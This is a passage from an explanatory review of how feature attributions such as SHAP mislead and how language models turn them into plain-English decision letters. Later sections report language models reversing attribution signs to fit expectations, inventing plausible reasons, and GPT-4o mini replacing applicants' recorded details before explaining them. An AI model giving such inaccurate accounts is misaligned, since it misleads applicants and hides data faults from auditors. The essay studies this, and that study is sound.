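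The −2 is arithmetically correct, because the model would output 3 instead of 1 if the balance stayed at 3 and the payday effect were 0. But no such applicant can exist, because soundness is always +1 or −1. Conditional SHAP avoids the impossible applicant but still gives the payday effect credit. If that effect follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, average soundness is about 0.64 given only the balance of 3, 0 given only the payday effect, and 1 given both. The payday effect therefore adds nothing if it comes first and 0.36 if it comes after the balance. Averaging the two gives it about +0.18, with the opposite sign from before.

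Wilming and colleagues also derive the values for when the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. Interventional SHAP gives the suppressor a nonzero value whenever there is any correlation. The model's weight on the suppressor can be more than twice its weight on the informative feature, so a tool that passes only the largest SHAP values to a language model won't reliably filter out the suppressor, and might even keep it and drop the informative feature.

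*cc-Shapley* (2026) traces the problem to collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes, as the balance is here. Payday is unrelated to soundness among applicants in general, but among those with the same balance, people whose wages arrived yesterday are probably worse off. A model is right to use this, but it would be hard to explain in a letter. The paper argues that measuring the importance of features in combination requires knowing the causes behind the data, which a training table doesn't contain.

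### What would make an attribution correct?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, conclude from such cases that researchers have never properly defined a correct attribution. In their view, developers usually invent an algorithm first and then treat whatever it produces as the importance of the features. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property:

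$$e_j\ \text{indicates importance}\ \Rightarrow\ X_j\not\perp Y$$

Here *e* is the score that the method gives feature *j*, and the crossed-out symbol means "is not independent of". The condition requires that any feature a method marks as important be statistically related, by itself, to the outcome *Y*. Both versions of SHAP fail because they assign importance to the payday effect.

People use explanations to find faults in models and data, make scientific discoveries or learn what to change. Haufe and colleagues argue that all of these uses assume that a feature listed as important is connected to the outcome. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model corrects for age, and an attribution method then lists age as important. A doctor could easily conclude, wrongly, that age affects the risk of the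 disease. They describe a similar problem in hiring, where a model that puts weight on an applicant's sex may be using it to predict performance or to remove the effect of sex from another feature. A regulator would need to respond to these two cases in opposite ways, but the attribution doesn't show which one applies.

The usual tests of an attribution don't catch the problem. Most remove a supposedly important feature and check whether the model's predictions get worse. Removing the payday effect makes the lender's predictions worse, so an attribution that credits this effect passes the test. Choosing a simpler model doesn't help much either, because the lender's model is already a single subtraction.

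Haufe and colleagues want developers to start with what users need to know, define it mathematically, and test their methods on artificial data with known answers. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) had already run such a test on synthetic images in which they knew which pixels differed between the classes. Most of the methods they tried, including SHAP, could not separate the informative pixels from the suppressors. A method called Pattern avoids this mistake by calculating how each feature varies with the model's output. In the lender's case, the output equals soundness, so Pattern assigns 1 to the balance and 0 to the payday effect.

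Defenders of SHAP reply that it is meant to describe the model, not the data. Chen and colleagues write that "being true to the model is the best choice for most applications." On this view, the −2 is correct because the model does subtract the payday effect, and any false conclusion about paydays is the reader's mistake. This argument has merit, because SHAP has an exact definition, and an auditor who wants to know which columns affect a model should find payday on the list, where Pattern would leave it out. But describing a model is harder than it sounds. People with recent and distant paydays get the same scores from the lender's model on average, so it isn't obvious that the model "uses" payday in the ordinary sense.

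For letters to lay readers, Haufe and colleagues seem to have the stronger case, because hardly anyone will read "your recent payday counted against you" as describing a subtraction. But their property would not have identified the paper form as a confound. Paper applicants do default more often, 23% against 7%, so a method can satisfy the property and still assign importance to the form. Pattern would do so even for the ideal model that uses only the branch, because that model's predictions are higher on average for paper applicants. Haufe and colleagues call their property necessary but not sufficient, and add that recognising a confound requires knowledge of how the data came about.

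### Watermarks on cats and dogs

For photographs, an attribution may not depend mainly on what the model has learned, though both sides of this argument assume it does. In a well-known success for explanation tools, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a model that distinguished horses from cars. The method highlighted a photographer's watermark, which turned out to be more common in one class than in the other. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether the method would have highlighted the watermark anyway. Three of the four researchers, Clark, Wilming and Haufe, also co-wrote the case for formal correctness.

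The researchers took 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had one, and in the third, none did. They trained 25 neural networks on each version, using five splits of the data and five random starting points, and tested every network on all three versions. The table gives the average scores for telling dogs from cats, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

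| Training photographs | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92 | 79 | 86 |
| Balanced | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Without watermarks | 85 | 87 | 90 |

The networks trained on confounded photographs had learned to rely on the watermark, since their score dropped by 13 points when the watermark no longer distinguished dogs from cats. The other networks did not rely on it. If attributions reflect what a network has learned, they should give the watermark much more importance in the confounded networks than in the others.

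The explanations barely distinguished networks trained on confounded photographs from those trained on balanced ones. Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods, including a form of SHAP for neural networks. For each photograph, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was around 1 for photographs without a watermark and around 2 for the same photographs with one, regardless of how the network had been trained. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, while the type of training data explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark's importance was slightly higher in the confounded networks, a statistically significant difference but far too small to help someone looking at one image. It was highest in networks trained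 without any watermarked photographs.

A simple edge-detection filter, which involves no trained model, produced similar pictures. To test whether the methods were following edges or brightness, the researchers reversed the colour coding so that high numbers meant dark pixels. The photographs stayed the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. But with the form of SHAP they tested and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. If a method reflected what the network had learned, changing the colour coding should not have reversed the watermark's effect.

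A second experiment used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded version, the researchers darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. Networks trained on it scored 97 on similar pictures and 64 on balanced ones, an even larger drop than with the watermarks. All but one of the methods again gave brightness more importance in brighter pictures, whatever the network had learned.

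These results weaken the horse example considerably, because the attribution would probably have highlighted the watermark even if the network had ignored it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, had also found that attributions can raise such false alarms. The results don't transfer directly to loan data, because a table has no edges or bright patches, and interventional SHAP gives exactly 0 to a column that the model ignores. The linear formula does have a faint parallel, since a SHAP value grows with the applicant's distance from the average. The feature at the top of a letter may therefore be there mostly because the applicant is unusual in that respect.

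### Hospital scanners and tumour slides

In shortcut learning, a model relies on an easy clue that happens to go with the right answer. The best-documented cases come from medicine, where hospitals keep detailed records of how they made each image. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients, and 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. The image model detected fractures with a score of 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. From the same X-rays, other models scored 1 for identifying which scanner model was used, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

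The researchers then changed the test so that the patients without fractures were increasingly similar to those with fractures. When they matched the patients by age and sex, the image model's score was 0.76. When they also matched them by body mass index, pain and recent falls, it fell to 0.67. When they added the hospital's own variables, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, no better than guessing. A model that used only the hospital variables scored 0.89, higher than any of the image model's scores.

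Other researchers, including Adebayo and colleagues, cite this as a model that relied on the type of scanner. But Badgeley and colleagues showed only that the patient and hospital variables together accounted for the model's success. They didn't isolate the scanner's share. Other models could identify the scanner from the X-rays, but that proves little about whether this model relied on it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns against this inference, because a model may contain information about a scanner or hospital without using it. Shortcuts also aren't inevitable. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on a fracture detector built by Gale and colleagues, the detector scored 0.99 both before and after, although there were fewer variables to match.

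The 2026 paper *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* isolates the effect of the imaging device. Photoacoustic imaging uses light and sound to look inside tissue, and the researchers trained models to recognise a disease of the arteries while varying how strongly the choice of device was linked to the diagnosis. A model trained on data with a moderate link did well only on test data with the same link or a stronger one, and its score dropped sharply on other test data. A model trained without the link stayed stable. Hospitals leave similar traces in microscope slides. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes a comparison of 20 large pathology models on 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres, in which several models grouped the images more by centre than by biology.

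Shortcuts can come from biology as well as equipment. Laboratories test tumours for mutations in the BRAF gene, and developers hope to replace some such tests with models that examine tissue slides. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) analysed these models on more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, bowel, lung and womb cancers. In bowel cancer, BRAF mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. The models had learned the combination rather than the mutation itself. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, accuracy fell substantially when the researchers looked only at one group of patients, such as those whose tumours had the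 instability. For some predictions, the models' accuracy was just over 80%, compared with about 75% using the tumour grade that pathologists already assign.

This case is harder than the paper form, because the mutation and the instability are biologically linked and cleaning the data would not remove that link. But the two call for different treatment, so confusing them "would misguide treatment selection", according to the paper, as quoted in The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'*. Dawood and colleagues could find the problem because they had a separate record of each tumour's instability, much as the bank could have found its own with a record of the branch. An attribution map would be less help, as it would presumably highlight tumour tissue whichever of the two the model had detected. A patient could then read in a narrative, accurately,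 that the model had found tissue typical of tumours with a BRAF mutation, when their own tumour had only the instability.

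## Wrong labels and leaked answers

At the bank where the paper form stood in for the branch, everyone marked as a defaulter had in fact defaulted. In many other data sets, some recorded outcomes are wrong, which statisticians call label noise. Its effect on an explanation depends on whether the errors are spread evenly or fall mostly on one group.

### Errors that fall on everyone

Suppose a clerk at that bank enters 10% of the outcomes the wrong way round, at random. Of the paper applicants, 23% really defaulted. The records still show nine tenths of them as defaulters (20.7%) and add a tenth of the 77% who repaid (7.7%), so the recorded default rate is 28.4%. For online applicants, it rises from 7% to 15.6%. In general, if the true rate is *p* and a share *ρ* of the labels flips, the recorded rate is

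$$p'=(1-\rho)\,p+\rho\,(1-p)=\rho+(1-2\rho)\,p$$

Every gap between groups is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2*ρ*, here 0.8. The gap between paper and online applicants falls from 16 points to 12.8, and the SHAP value for paper falls from +8 to +6.4. The applicant still sees the correct sign, but with a smaller attribution.

The predicted risks also go up, because most borrowers repay, so random flips create more false defaulters than they hide. Of the bank's 2,000 loans, 170 repaid ones now count as defaults and only 30 defaults count as repaid. With accurate records, a bank with a threshold of 25% would have lent to paper applicants, but now it refuses them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites work by Gruber and colleagues for the general point that training on error-prone labels biases a model systematically even when the individual errors follow no pattern.

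### Errors that fall on one group

Suppose a bank has lent to 1,000 renters and 1,000 homeowners, and 10% of each group defaulted. The bank marks a loan as defaulted if the final letter to the borrower comes back undelivered. Renters move more often, so a tenth of the 900 who repaid are recorded as defaulters. Together with the 100 real defaulters, these 90 bring the renters' recorded default rate to 19%, while the homeowners' rate stays at 10%.

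The model learns a difference that does not exist. The average prediction is 14.5%, so SHAP gives renting +4.5 points, which correctly describes the model. A language model asked for a reason could easily write that renters tend to have less stable finances.

Testing the model on other loans from the same files would make matters worse, because about 19% of the renters in the test would also appear as defaulters. One common measure of error squares the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and averages the result over all borrowers. The table compares the bank's model with one that predicts the true rate for renters.

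| Prediction for renters | Error on the bank's records | Error on corrected records |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (the bank's model) | 0.154 | 0.098 |
| 10% (the true rate) | 0.162 | 0.090 |

The bank would reject the better model if it compared the two on its own records. Random label errors at least lower the test score, though a low score could also mean that default is hard to predict.

A renter who gets the refusal letter can't find the fault either. Their own details are correct, including the fact that they rent. The errors are in the records of 90 other people, and an attribution for one applicant doesn't compare anyone's recorded outcome with what really happened.

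In real data, labeling errors of this kind often result from unequal access to services. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of medical data, where illnesses go undiagnosed in people who struggle to see a doctor. A model trained on such data learns to classify these people as healthy.

### How common are wrong labels?

Some of the best estimates of labelling errors come from photographs, because people can look at them again. ImageNet is the collection researchers most often use to measure image recognition. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had a team of seven trained annotators relabel the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, the part used for testing. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and 3.8% of the photographs showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Some mistakes were hard to spot.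 To confirm that a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, the team traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They did not check the training set, but they found that other test collections derived from ImageNet had inherited its problems.

The corrections also suggest that models learn labelling mistakes. EVA-02, an image model trained on labelled photographs, was right 97% of the time on photographs with a single, correct original label, against 81% for the general-purpose GPT-5.4. On single-label photographs where the original label was wrong, EVA-02 was right 36% of the time and GPT-5.4 46%. These photographs are harder for every model, but we would expect GPT-5.4 to do better on them if EVA-02 had learned ImageNet's labelling patterns, including the errors.

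An annotator can't do the same with a loan file, because the applicant's details don't show whether they later repaid. Checking the label requires the bank's payment records.

### Accurate records of the wrong thing

A label can also be recorded perfectly but measure something other than what the user cares about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a widely used program for choosing patients who need extra help. The program predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

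The bank could correct its renters' labels from its payment records. More accurate bills would not have helped the Black patients, because the program needed a different label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a better label isn't always available. A health system could assess patients' needs in detail if it overcame the practical obstacles, but nobody can observe all the crimes people commit.

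Programs that predict reoffending often use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) explains that people who live in a heavily policed neighbourhood are more likely to be rearrested, but that this doesn't make them more likely to commit a crime. An attribution that gives weight to the neighbourhood is correct for a model that predicts arrests. It becomes misleading when the plain-English explanation calls the prediction a "risk of reoffending", and a language model will probably use that phrase if the prompt does.

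Welfare fraud is similar, because it depends on what the claimant intended. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used a label that covered any claim with an inaccuracy, including honest mistakes. Testing a model against that label can only show that it finds inaccurate claims. Coston proposes comparing how well a model predicts an acceptable outcome with how well it predicts something it shouldn't, such as an applicant's race. In an admissions example, the model passed this test for gender but not for race. A failed test is inconclusive, but unlike an attribution, it gives developers a reason to reconsider the label.

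### Features that contain the answer

Leakage occurs when a feature contains information that nobody would have when making a real prediction. Such a feature often predicts extremely well, so it gets a large attribution. It is also easy to explain, because it is usually a consequence of the outcome.

Hadji Misheva, Hirsa and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI in Credit Risk Management*, trained five models to separate repaid LendingClub loans from defaults, and all five were right more than 99% of the time. The features included figures that no lender has when someone applies: the total amount the borrower had paid so far, the size of the last payment, and any money recovered after LendingClub had written off the loan.

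SHAP put all three among the five most important features. The researchers also used LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to similar cases. For one borrower, it listed $450 in recoveries as a reason to predict default, although a lender recovers money in this way only after a default. Hadji Misheva and colleagues judged the models' reasoning to be "in line with financial logic" and wrote that companies could approve such loans with confidence. They questioned one effect, that owning a home raised a borrower's predicted risk, but home ownership is a legitimate feature because a lender can know it in advance. The specialists accepted the leaked features when they judged the explanations by whether they made sense.

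A LendingClub model can reach accuracy in the high 90s when its features include total payments, which leak the answer. In *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), a decision tree without that information was right 79.8% of the time, no better than predicting that everyone repays. *CredWise* (2026), a later explainable system for the same loans, leaves out the last payment because it comes after the loan is issued.

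A leak can also be spread over many features. In *PaMIR*, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) audited public data sets on credit default by checking whether the lender could have known each column's value when scoring the application. In records from the lender Bondora, 31 columns failed this check. An earlier version of the audit removed only columns that predicted default almost perfectly by themselves, and would have caught just one of the 31. The other 30 together predicted default perfectly. As with the overlapping ratios at OCBC, each column's share of the attribution might be too small for it to appear in the narrative.

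In a set of US small-business loans, the loan term leaked the outcome. Of the loans whose term was a multiple of 12 months, 3.6% defaulted, compared with 87.7% of the others. Lenders usually set terms in whole years, so the other terms presumably show when a failed loan ended.

Leakage is common in medical research too. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, predicted deaths in hospital using only diagnosis codes, which hospitals finalise after the patient has left. Their models had nearly perfect scores of at least 0.97. The most important codes included brain death and palliative care. Anyone would notice brain death in an explanation, but one model also relied on superficial injuries to the cornea. They suggest that doctors record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable. Of 92 published models that predicted an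 outcome of the same hospital stay, 37 used diagnosis codes, although the documentation for their database warns against it.

Choosing a model that people can read directly does not remove the leak. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used answers from 442,067 people in a US health survey to identify those who had had a heart attack. Ten models, one of them fully readable, all scored about 0.89. The researchers then removed two features, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, because they considered them consequences of the heart attack. Every model's score fell by about 0.05, including the readable one's. Some of the lost accuracy may have been legitimate, since angina can also come before a heart attack. An explanation that links angina to heart attacks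 is medically sound, so a reader would have no reason to object to it.

### Who notices a wrong label?

Explanations sometimes seem to help people find labelling errors. In *Explaining Explanations using Large Language Models*, Lungu and Trăușan-Matu (2025) worked with 50,000 IMDB film reviews labelled positive or negative. Their classifier was trained on different reviews, so it had not learned from any mistakes in the IMDB labels. They applied SHAP and LIME to its predictions and had three language models explain the results in plain English. These summaries let them quickly see when a review, its prediction and the explanation did not fit together, which led them to what they believe are wrong labels.

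The two published examples of wrong labels are doubtful, however, because both labels may well be right. In the review labelled negative, the writer calls a Carrot Top comedy a "Masterpiece" and gives it 10/10, which reads like sarcasm. In the review labelled positive, the writer regrets the cancellation of a series that "had a good premise and great actors".

The researchers noticed these cases themselves, with the full review, its label and the prediction in front of them as well as the explanation. They did not test whether lay users could do the same. A refused loan applicant has only the prediction and the explanation, and there is no label to compare them with because the applicant never got the loan.

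Lungu and Trăușan-Matu also found that the language models' explanations sometimes included doubts about whether a word should have influenced the classifier, and they wrote a prompt to prevent this. The prompt is a sensible way to keep an explanation faithful to the attribution, but it removes comments that could have warned a reader. For a made-up review, the classifier had given "decent" more weight than "never watch again" and "absolutely terrible" together, and the explanations mentioned this problem when comments were allowed. When the classifier was wrong, Claude sometimes built its explanation around the words that supported the correct answer, which would make a bad prediction harder to spot.

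The phishing study *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues, 2026) reports far more suspect labels. The researchers trained a language model to separate spam from legitimate emails, then flagged every email where the model was more than 91% confident in an answer that contradicted the label. They flagged 9,834 of 54,743 emails, or 18%. They used SHAP only afterwards, to see which words had driven particular predictions, such as "MONEY" and "Opportunity" in a marketing scam labelled as legitimate. They could recognise the scam because they had the email and its label.

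Nobody has checked most of the flagged emails, so the 18% is not an error rate. It is also hard to reconcile with the model's results on test emails from the same three collections, where its predictions matched 91% of the labels and differed from only 9%. Bobe and colleagues did find some clear mistakes, including a "Nigerian prince" email labelled as legitimate. The wrong labels also made the model's test score misleading, because they caused correct predictions to count as errors.

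The model still classified that email as spam after training on it with the wrong label, presumably because it had learned from many similar scams with correct labels. This method can therefore find scattered errors, but works badly when errors are concentrated in one group. At the bank with the undelivered letters, the model is 90% confident that a homeowner will repay and 81% confident that a renter will. If the bank flagged every label that the model contradicted with more than 85% confidence, it would flag the 100 homeowners who really defaulted and none of the 90 renters whose labels are wrong.

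## Errors the language model adds to the explanation

A letter to one of those renters could mislead them even if it repeated the attribution exactly. Language models also sometimes change the attribution, usually towards what most people would expect, and then give a reason for the changed version. If the attribution looked odd because the data were faulty, the change can remove the only visible sign of the fault.

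### Scoring a narrative against its attribution

Checking thousands of narratives by hand would take too long, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave the work to a second language model, the extractor. It receives the narrative, a description of the data set and a list of the features, but no SHAP values. For each feature in the narrative, it fills in four fields:

- Rank: the feature's place in the order of importance that the narrative implies.
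- Sign: +1 if the narrative has the feature raising the prediction, −1 if lowering it.
- Value: the person's figure for that feature, or nothing if the narrative leaves it out.
- Assumption: the reason the narrative gives for the effect, in one sentence, or nothing.

In the football narrative from the same paper, the extractor put attempts on goal second, with a minus sign and the value 8. In the last field, it wrote, "More attempts generally indicate a more aggressive and dominant performance."

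A program then compares the first three fields with the figures in the writer's prompt. The accuracy for each field is

$$XA=\frac{\sum_{x_j\neq\varnothing}\delta_{x_j,\,x_j^*}}{n-\sum_{x_j=\varnothing}1}$$

Here *X* stands for rank, sign or value, and *n* is the number of features. For feature *j*, *x* is what the extractor found and *x*\* is the correct answer. The δ is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. An empty field is marked ∅, and the formula leaves it out of the count.

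Suppose a refused applicant's three largest SHAP values are +0.08 for a 48-month loan, +0.07 for an account balance of €150 and −0.03 for two loans repaid in the past, where a plus sign means a higher risk. The language model writes that the 48-month loan was the main reason for the refusal, followed by the low balance, and that the two past loans were a further concern, although they lowered the predicted risk.

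| Feature | Rank | Sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Account balance | 1 | 1 | not stated |
| Past loans | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 3/3 = 100% | 2/3 = 67% | 2/2 = 100% |

Leaving out the exact balance does not lower the score. Putting the balance ahead of the loan length would have cut rank accuracy to 1/3, because a swap counts as two errors. That swap would hardly matter to the applicant, since the two SHAP values are 0.08 and 0.07, but the wrong sign on repaid loans could lead someone to leave them off the next application.

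The extractor seems reliable enough for this job. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had a language model write 60 narratives from tables with shuffled SHAP values, and the extractor's output exposed a wrong rank or sign in every one. They also tested it on 60 narratives written by their own team. It flagged eight, seven of which did contain mistakes or wording too vague to score. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a newer extractor from a company that had made none of the language models they were testing. They checked its output for 100 narratives by hand and found 94 entirely correct. Only one of the six mistakes concerned a sign.

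A program can't mark the fourth field in the same way. Van den Bulck and colleagues left this field out when they reused the method, and so did He and Martens.

### The reversed tables

The four language models that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested in 2024 got at least 96% of the signs right when given correct SHAP tables. The researchers then falsified the tables by reversing the order of the four features and giving every feature the opposite of its true sign, so that scoring five goals might lower a team's chance of the award. A language model that followed the table would state the false signs. At the usual error rate, about 4% of the signs should have been true by accident.

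| Language model | Signs right with correct tables | True signs restored with reversed tables | Change in the perplexity of the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98–99% | 29–31% | −7 to +13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 96% | 31% | −18 to −12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98–99% | 24–27% | −1 to +14 |
| Mistral Large | 98–100% | 15–17.5% | −16 to −4 |

The ranges cover four runs of 60 narratives each. The language models had never seen the true signs, so they must have inferred them from general knowledge or from the rest of the prompt. They almost never restored the true order of importance, presumably because general knowledge doesn't help much in deciding whether loan length matters more than an account balance. In the school data, they most often changed the sign for the number of classes a pupil had failed, presumably because past failures are unlikely to help anyone pass. They restored even more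 signs on the German Credit data, from 21% for Mistral Large to 40% for Llama.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compare this with a known tendency of language models to follow what they learned in training over a prompt that contradicts it. That tendency probably explains most of the result, but two other things may have contributed. The prompt presumably still contained the original prediction, which a reversed table often could not sensibly explain, so a language model could have changed signs to fit the prediction. The extractor may also have read some odd statements as their sensible opposites. The test with shuffled tables showed that it found at least one error in each narrative, but did not show that it read every sign correctly.

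An auditor looking for faulty data would want to see the signs that the language models changed. If a school had entered weak pupils' failed classes under other pupils' names, a model trained on its records might learn that failures help. The attribution would show this, and a person without access to the data might notice it there. A language model that changes the sign to the expected one removes this clue and, because the prompt requires a reason, adds a sensible argument for the changed sign. In this experiment, the language models did this to between one in seven and nearly one in three of the signs.

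### Why perplexity missed the invented reasons

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to judge the reasons in the fourth field by their perplexity, which is

$$PPL=\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\Bigr)^{-1/N}$$

where *N* is the number of words or word fragments and *p* is the probability that a language model gave each one after reading those before it. If three words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, as if the language model had picked each word from four equally likely ones. Unreasonable statements should be harder to predict. For a small version of Llama 3, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

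In the first test, the researchers took 47 reasons from various narratives and rewrote each by hand to make it less reasonable. Perplexity rose for 42 of them, as it should. But the measure failed on the reasons that language models wrote for the reversed tables. Perplexity fell in every run for Llama and Mistral Large, and it rose in some runs and fell in others for the other two models.

People who deliberately spoil a reason often just reverse it, but a language model that has to explain an odd sign can produce a claim that sounds right by itself. For example, if a poor credit history appears to help an applicant, the model might write that people who have had money trouble learn to budget carefully. Once the extractor takes that sentence out of the narrative, it no longer seems strange. Where the language model had restored the true sign, the reason was presumably an ordinary one anyway.

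The researchers also measured how similar the narratives were to human-written ones. The reversal lowered average similarity from around 0.93 by about 0.01 at most, because most of the words stayed the same.

Even a perfect measure of plausibility would do little to reveal faulty data. The claim that people who apply on paper are less organised with their finances would score well, while a narrative that accurately reported a feature's unexpected sign would score badly.

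### Five language models and 400 bad predictions

In their November 2026 study, Van den Bulck and colleagues found the same behaviour with genuine tables as with the artificially reversed ones. Besides the German Credit data, they used records of employees in Saudi Arabia, Portuguese school pupils and US law students. From each data set they took 100 people for whom a random forest had predicted a bad outcome. The imagined consequences were a refused loan, a refused promotion, compulsory remedial classes and a rejected application to law school. Five language models then explained each decision from its top three SHAP values.

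| Language model | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy, German Credit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% | 60.5% |

With three features per narrative, Claude got about one sign wrong per 24 narratives, and GPT-4o mini got nearly one wrong per narrative. In 86% of the errors, the language model presented a favourable feature as a reason for the bad decision. This is the most common kind of plausible falsehood. Claude did this with 3% of favourable features, while the two small models, Ministral 14B and GPT-4o mini, did it with 51% to 59%.

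The overall sign accuracy makes the small models look better than they are. Judging from the error rates, roughly four in ten of the top features were favourable, so a program that called every feature harmful would have scored about 60%, not far below GPT-4o mini.

In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience lowered the predicted risk of leaving for everyone in the sample who had it. In 37 of 39 cases, GPT-4o mini's narratives described it as raising the risk, and gave the reason that more experience "correlates with stability and commitment". That is a reasonable belief about employees in general. If it is true, the random forest has learned something odd from the survey behind the data, and an employer should find out why, but the narratives give the employer no reason to look.

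Newer language models would presumably make fewer of these errors. None of the five was the latest available, and the researchers used a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5, to check their grammar. But price matters when a company sends letters in bulk, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 to 25 times as much as GPT-4o mini for the same amount of text. A lender that wants to keep applicants' details on its own computers may also prefer a small open model such as Ministral.

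### The wrong code table behind the German Credit data

The German Credit data produced the lowest average sign accuracy, and 43% of the sign errors there involved three values: no checking account, no or unknown savings, and a "critical" credit history. All three sound bad, but SHAP marked them as favourable. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time.

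There is a simple explanation for the odd signs, which Van den Bulck and colleagues don't mention. They took their data from UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994). The page for a corrected release, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), warns that the older one "suffers from severe errors in the coding information". *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data for research on fairness, prints the corrected codes. Matching the two versions by code number gives this:

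| Feature and code | Meaning in the 1994 table | Meaning in the corrected table |
|---|---|---|
| Checking account, 4 | No checking account | Balance of 200 marks or more |
| Savings, 5 | Unknown or no savings account | 1,000 marks or more |
| Credit history, 4 | Critical account, or other credits elsewhere | All credits at this bank paid back duly |

The random forest was apparently right to treat all three as favourable. It uses only the codes, and the fault is in the words someone attached to them. Anyone who asked why a person without savings should be a safer borrower might have found the fault. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* had advised against using the 1994 version for research on explanations, because its documentation would make the explanations counter-intuitive.

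The small models mostly hid the problem by changing the signs, while Claude kept the signs but made them sound normal. Its narrative for the applicant with the 48-month loan scored 100% for rank, sign and value. Claude correctly wrote that the applicant's "critical/other credits" history had helped, and added that over 40% of approved borrowers had the same history, "so this did not count against you". According to the corrected codes, this applicant had repaid every earlier loan from the bank.

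The same narrative puts the applicant's account balance between 0 and 200 marks, but the corrected code means the account was overdrawn. Many approved applicants appeared to have no account, and Claude described them as having "no checking account tied to the assessment", which makes the lack of an account sound like a technicality. It also called the requested 5,096 marks "nearly double the average". But someone altered all the loan amounts with an unknown formula before the data became public, so nobody can tell what the real ratio was.

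The wrong codes also affect the explanations that Cedro and Martens compared. These describe a 22-year-old woman who rents her home, but according to the corrected codes, this person lived rent-free and may have been a single man.

A real applicant could at least object to errors like these because they concern the applicant's own account, but the renters whose loans the bank had mislabelled had no chance to object.

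### Decisions that the top features don't support

In a third of the Portuguese cases, all three top features lowered the predicted risk of failing, yet the pupil still had to take remedial classes. This can happen because Van den Bulck and colleagues set the threshold for these classes at a predicted risk of only 10%. The prompt included the threshold, so a language model could have written that the pupil's record was good but the school had set a very cautious limit. Instead, Ministral and Mistral Large described some of the good features as risks. The line "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" appeared in narratives for pupils who had never failed a class.

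GPT-4o mini also sometimes changed the facts. In the Saudi data, it replaced some employees' details with the most common ones among employees with a favourable prediction, and then explained the substituted details. Its letters to some employees who had received job offers from other companies stated that they had received few, and described this as a possible sign of "a lack of confidence" in their job. These employees would know that the letter was wrong, but an investigator who checked their complaint against the database would find the correct entry and might conclude that the system was working properly.

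### Who gets the wrong explanations

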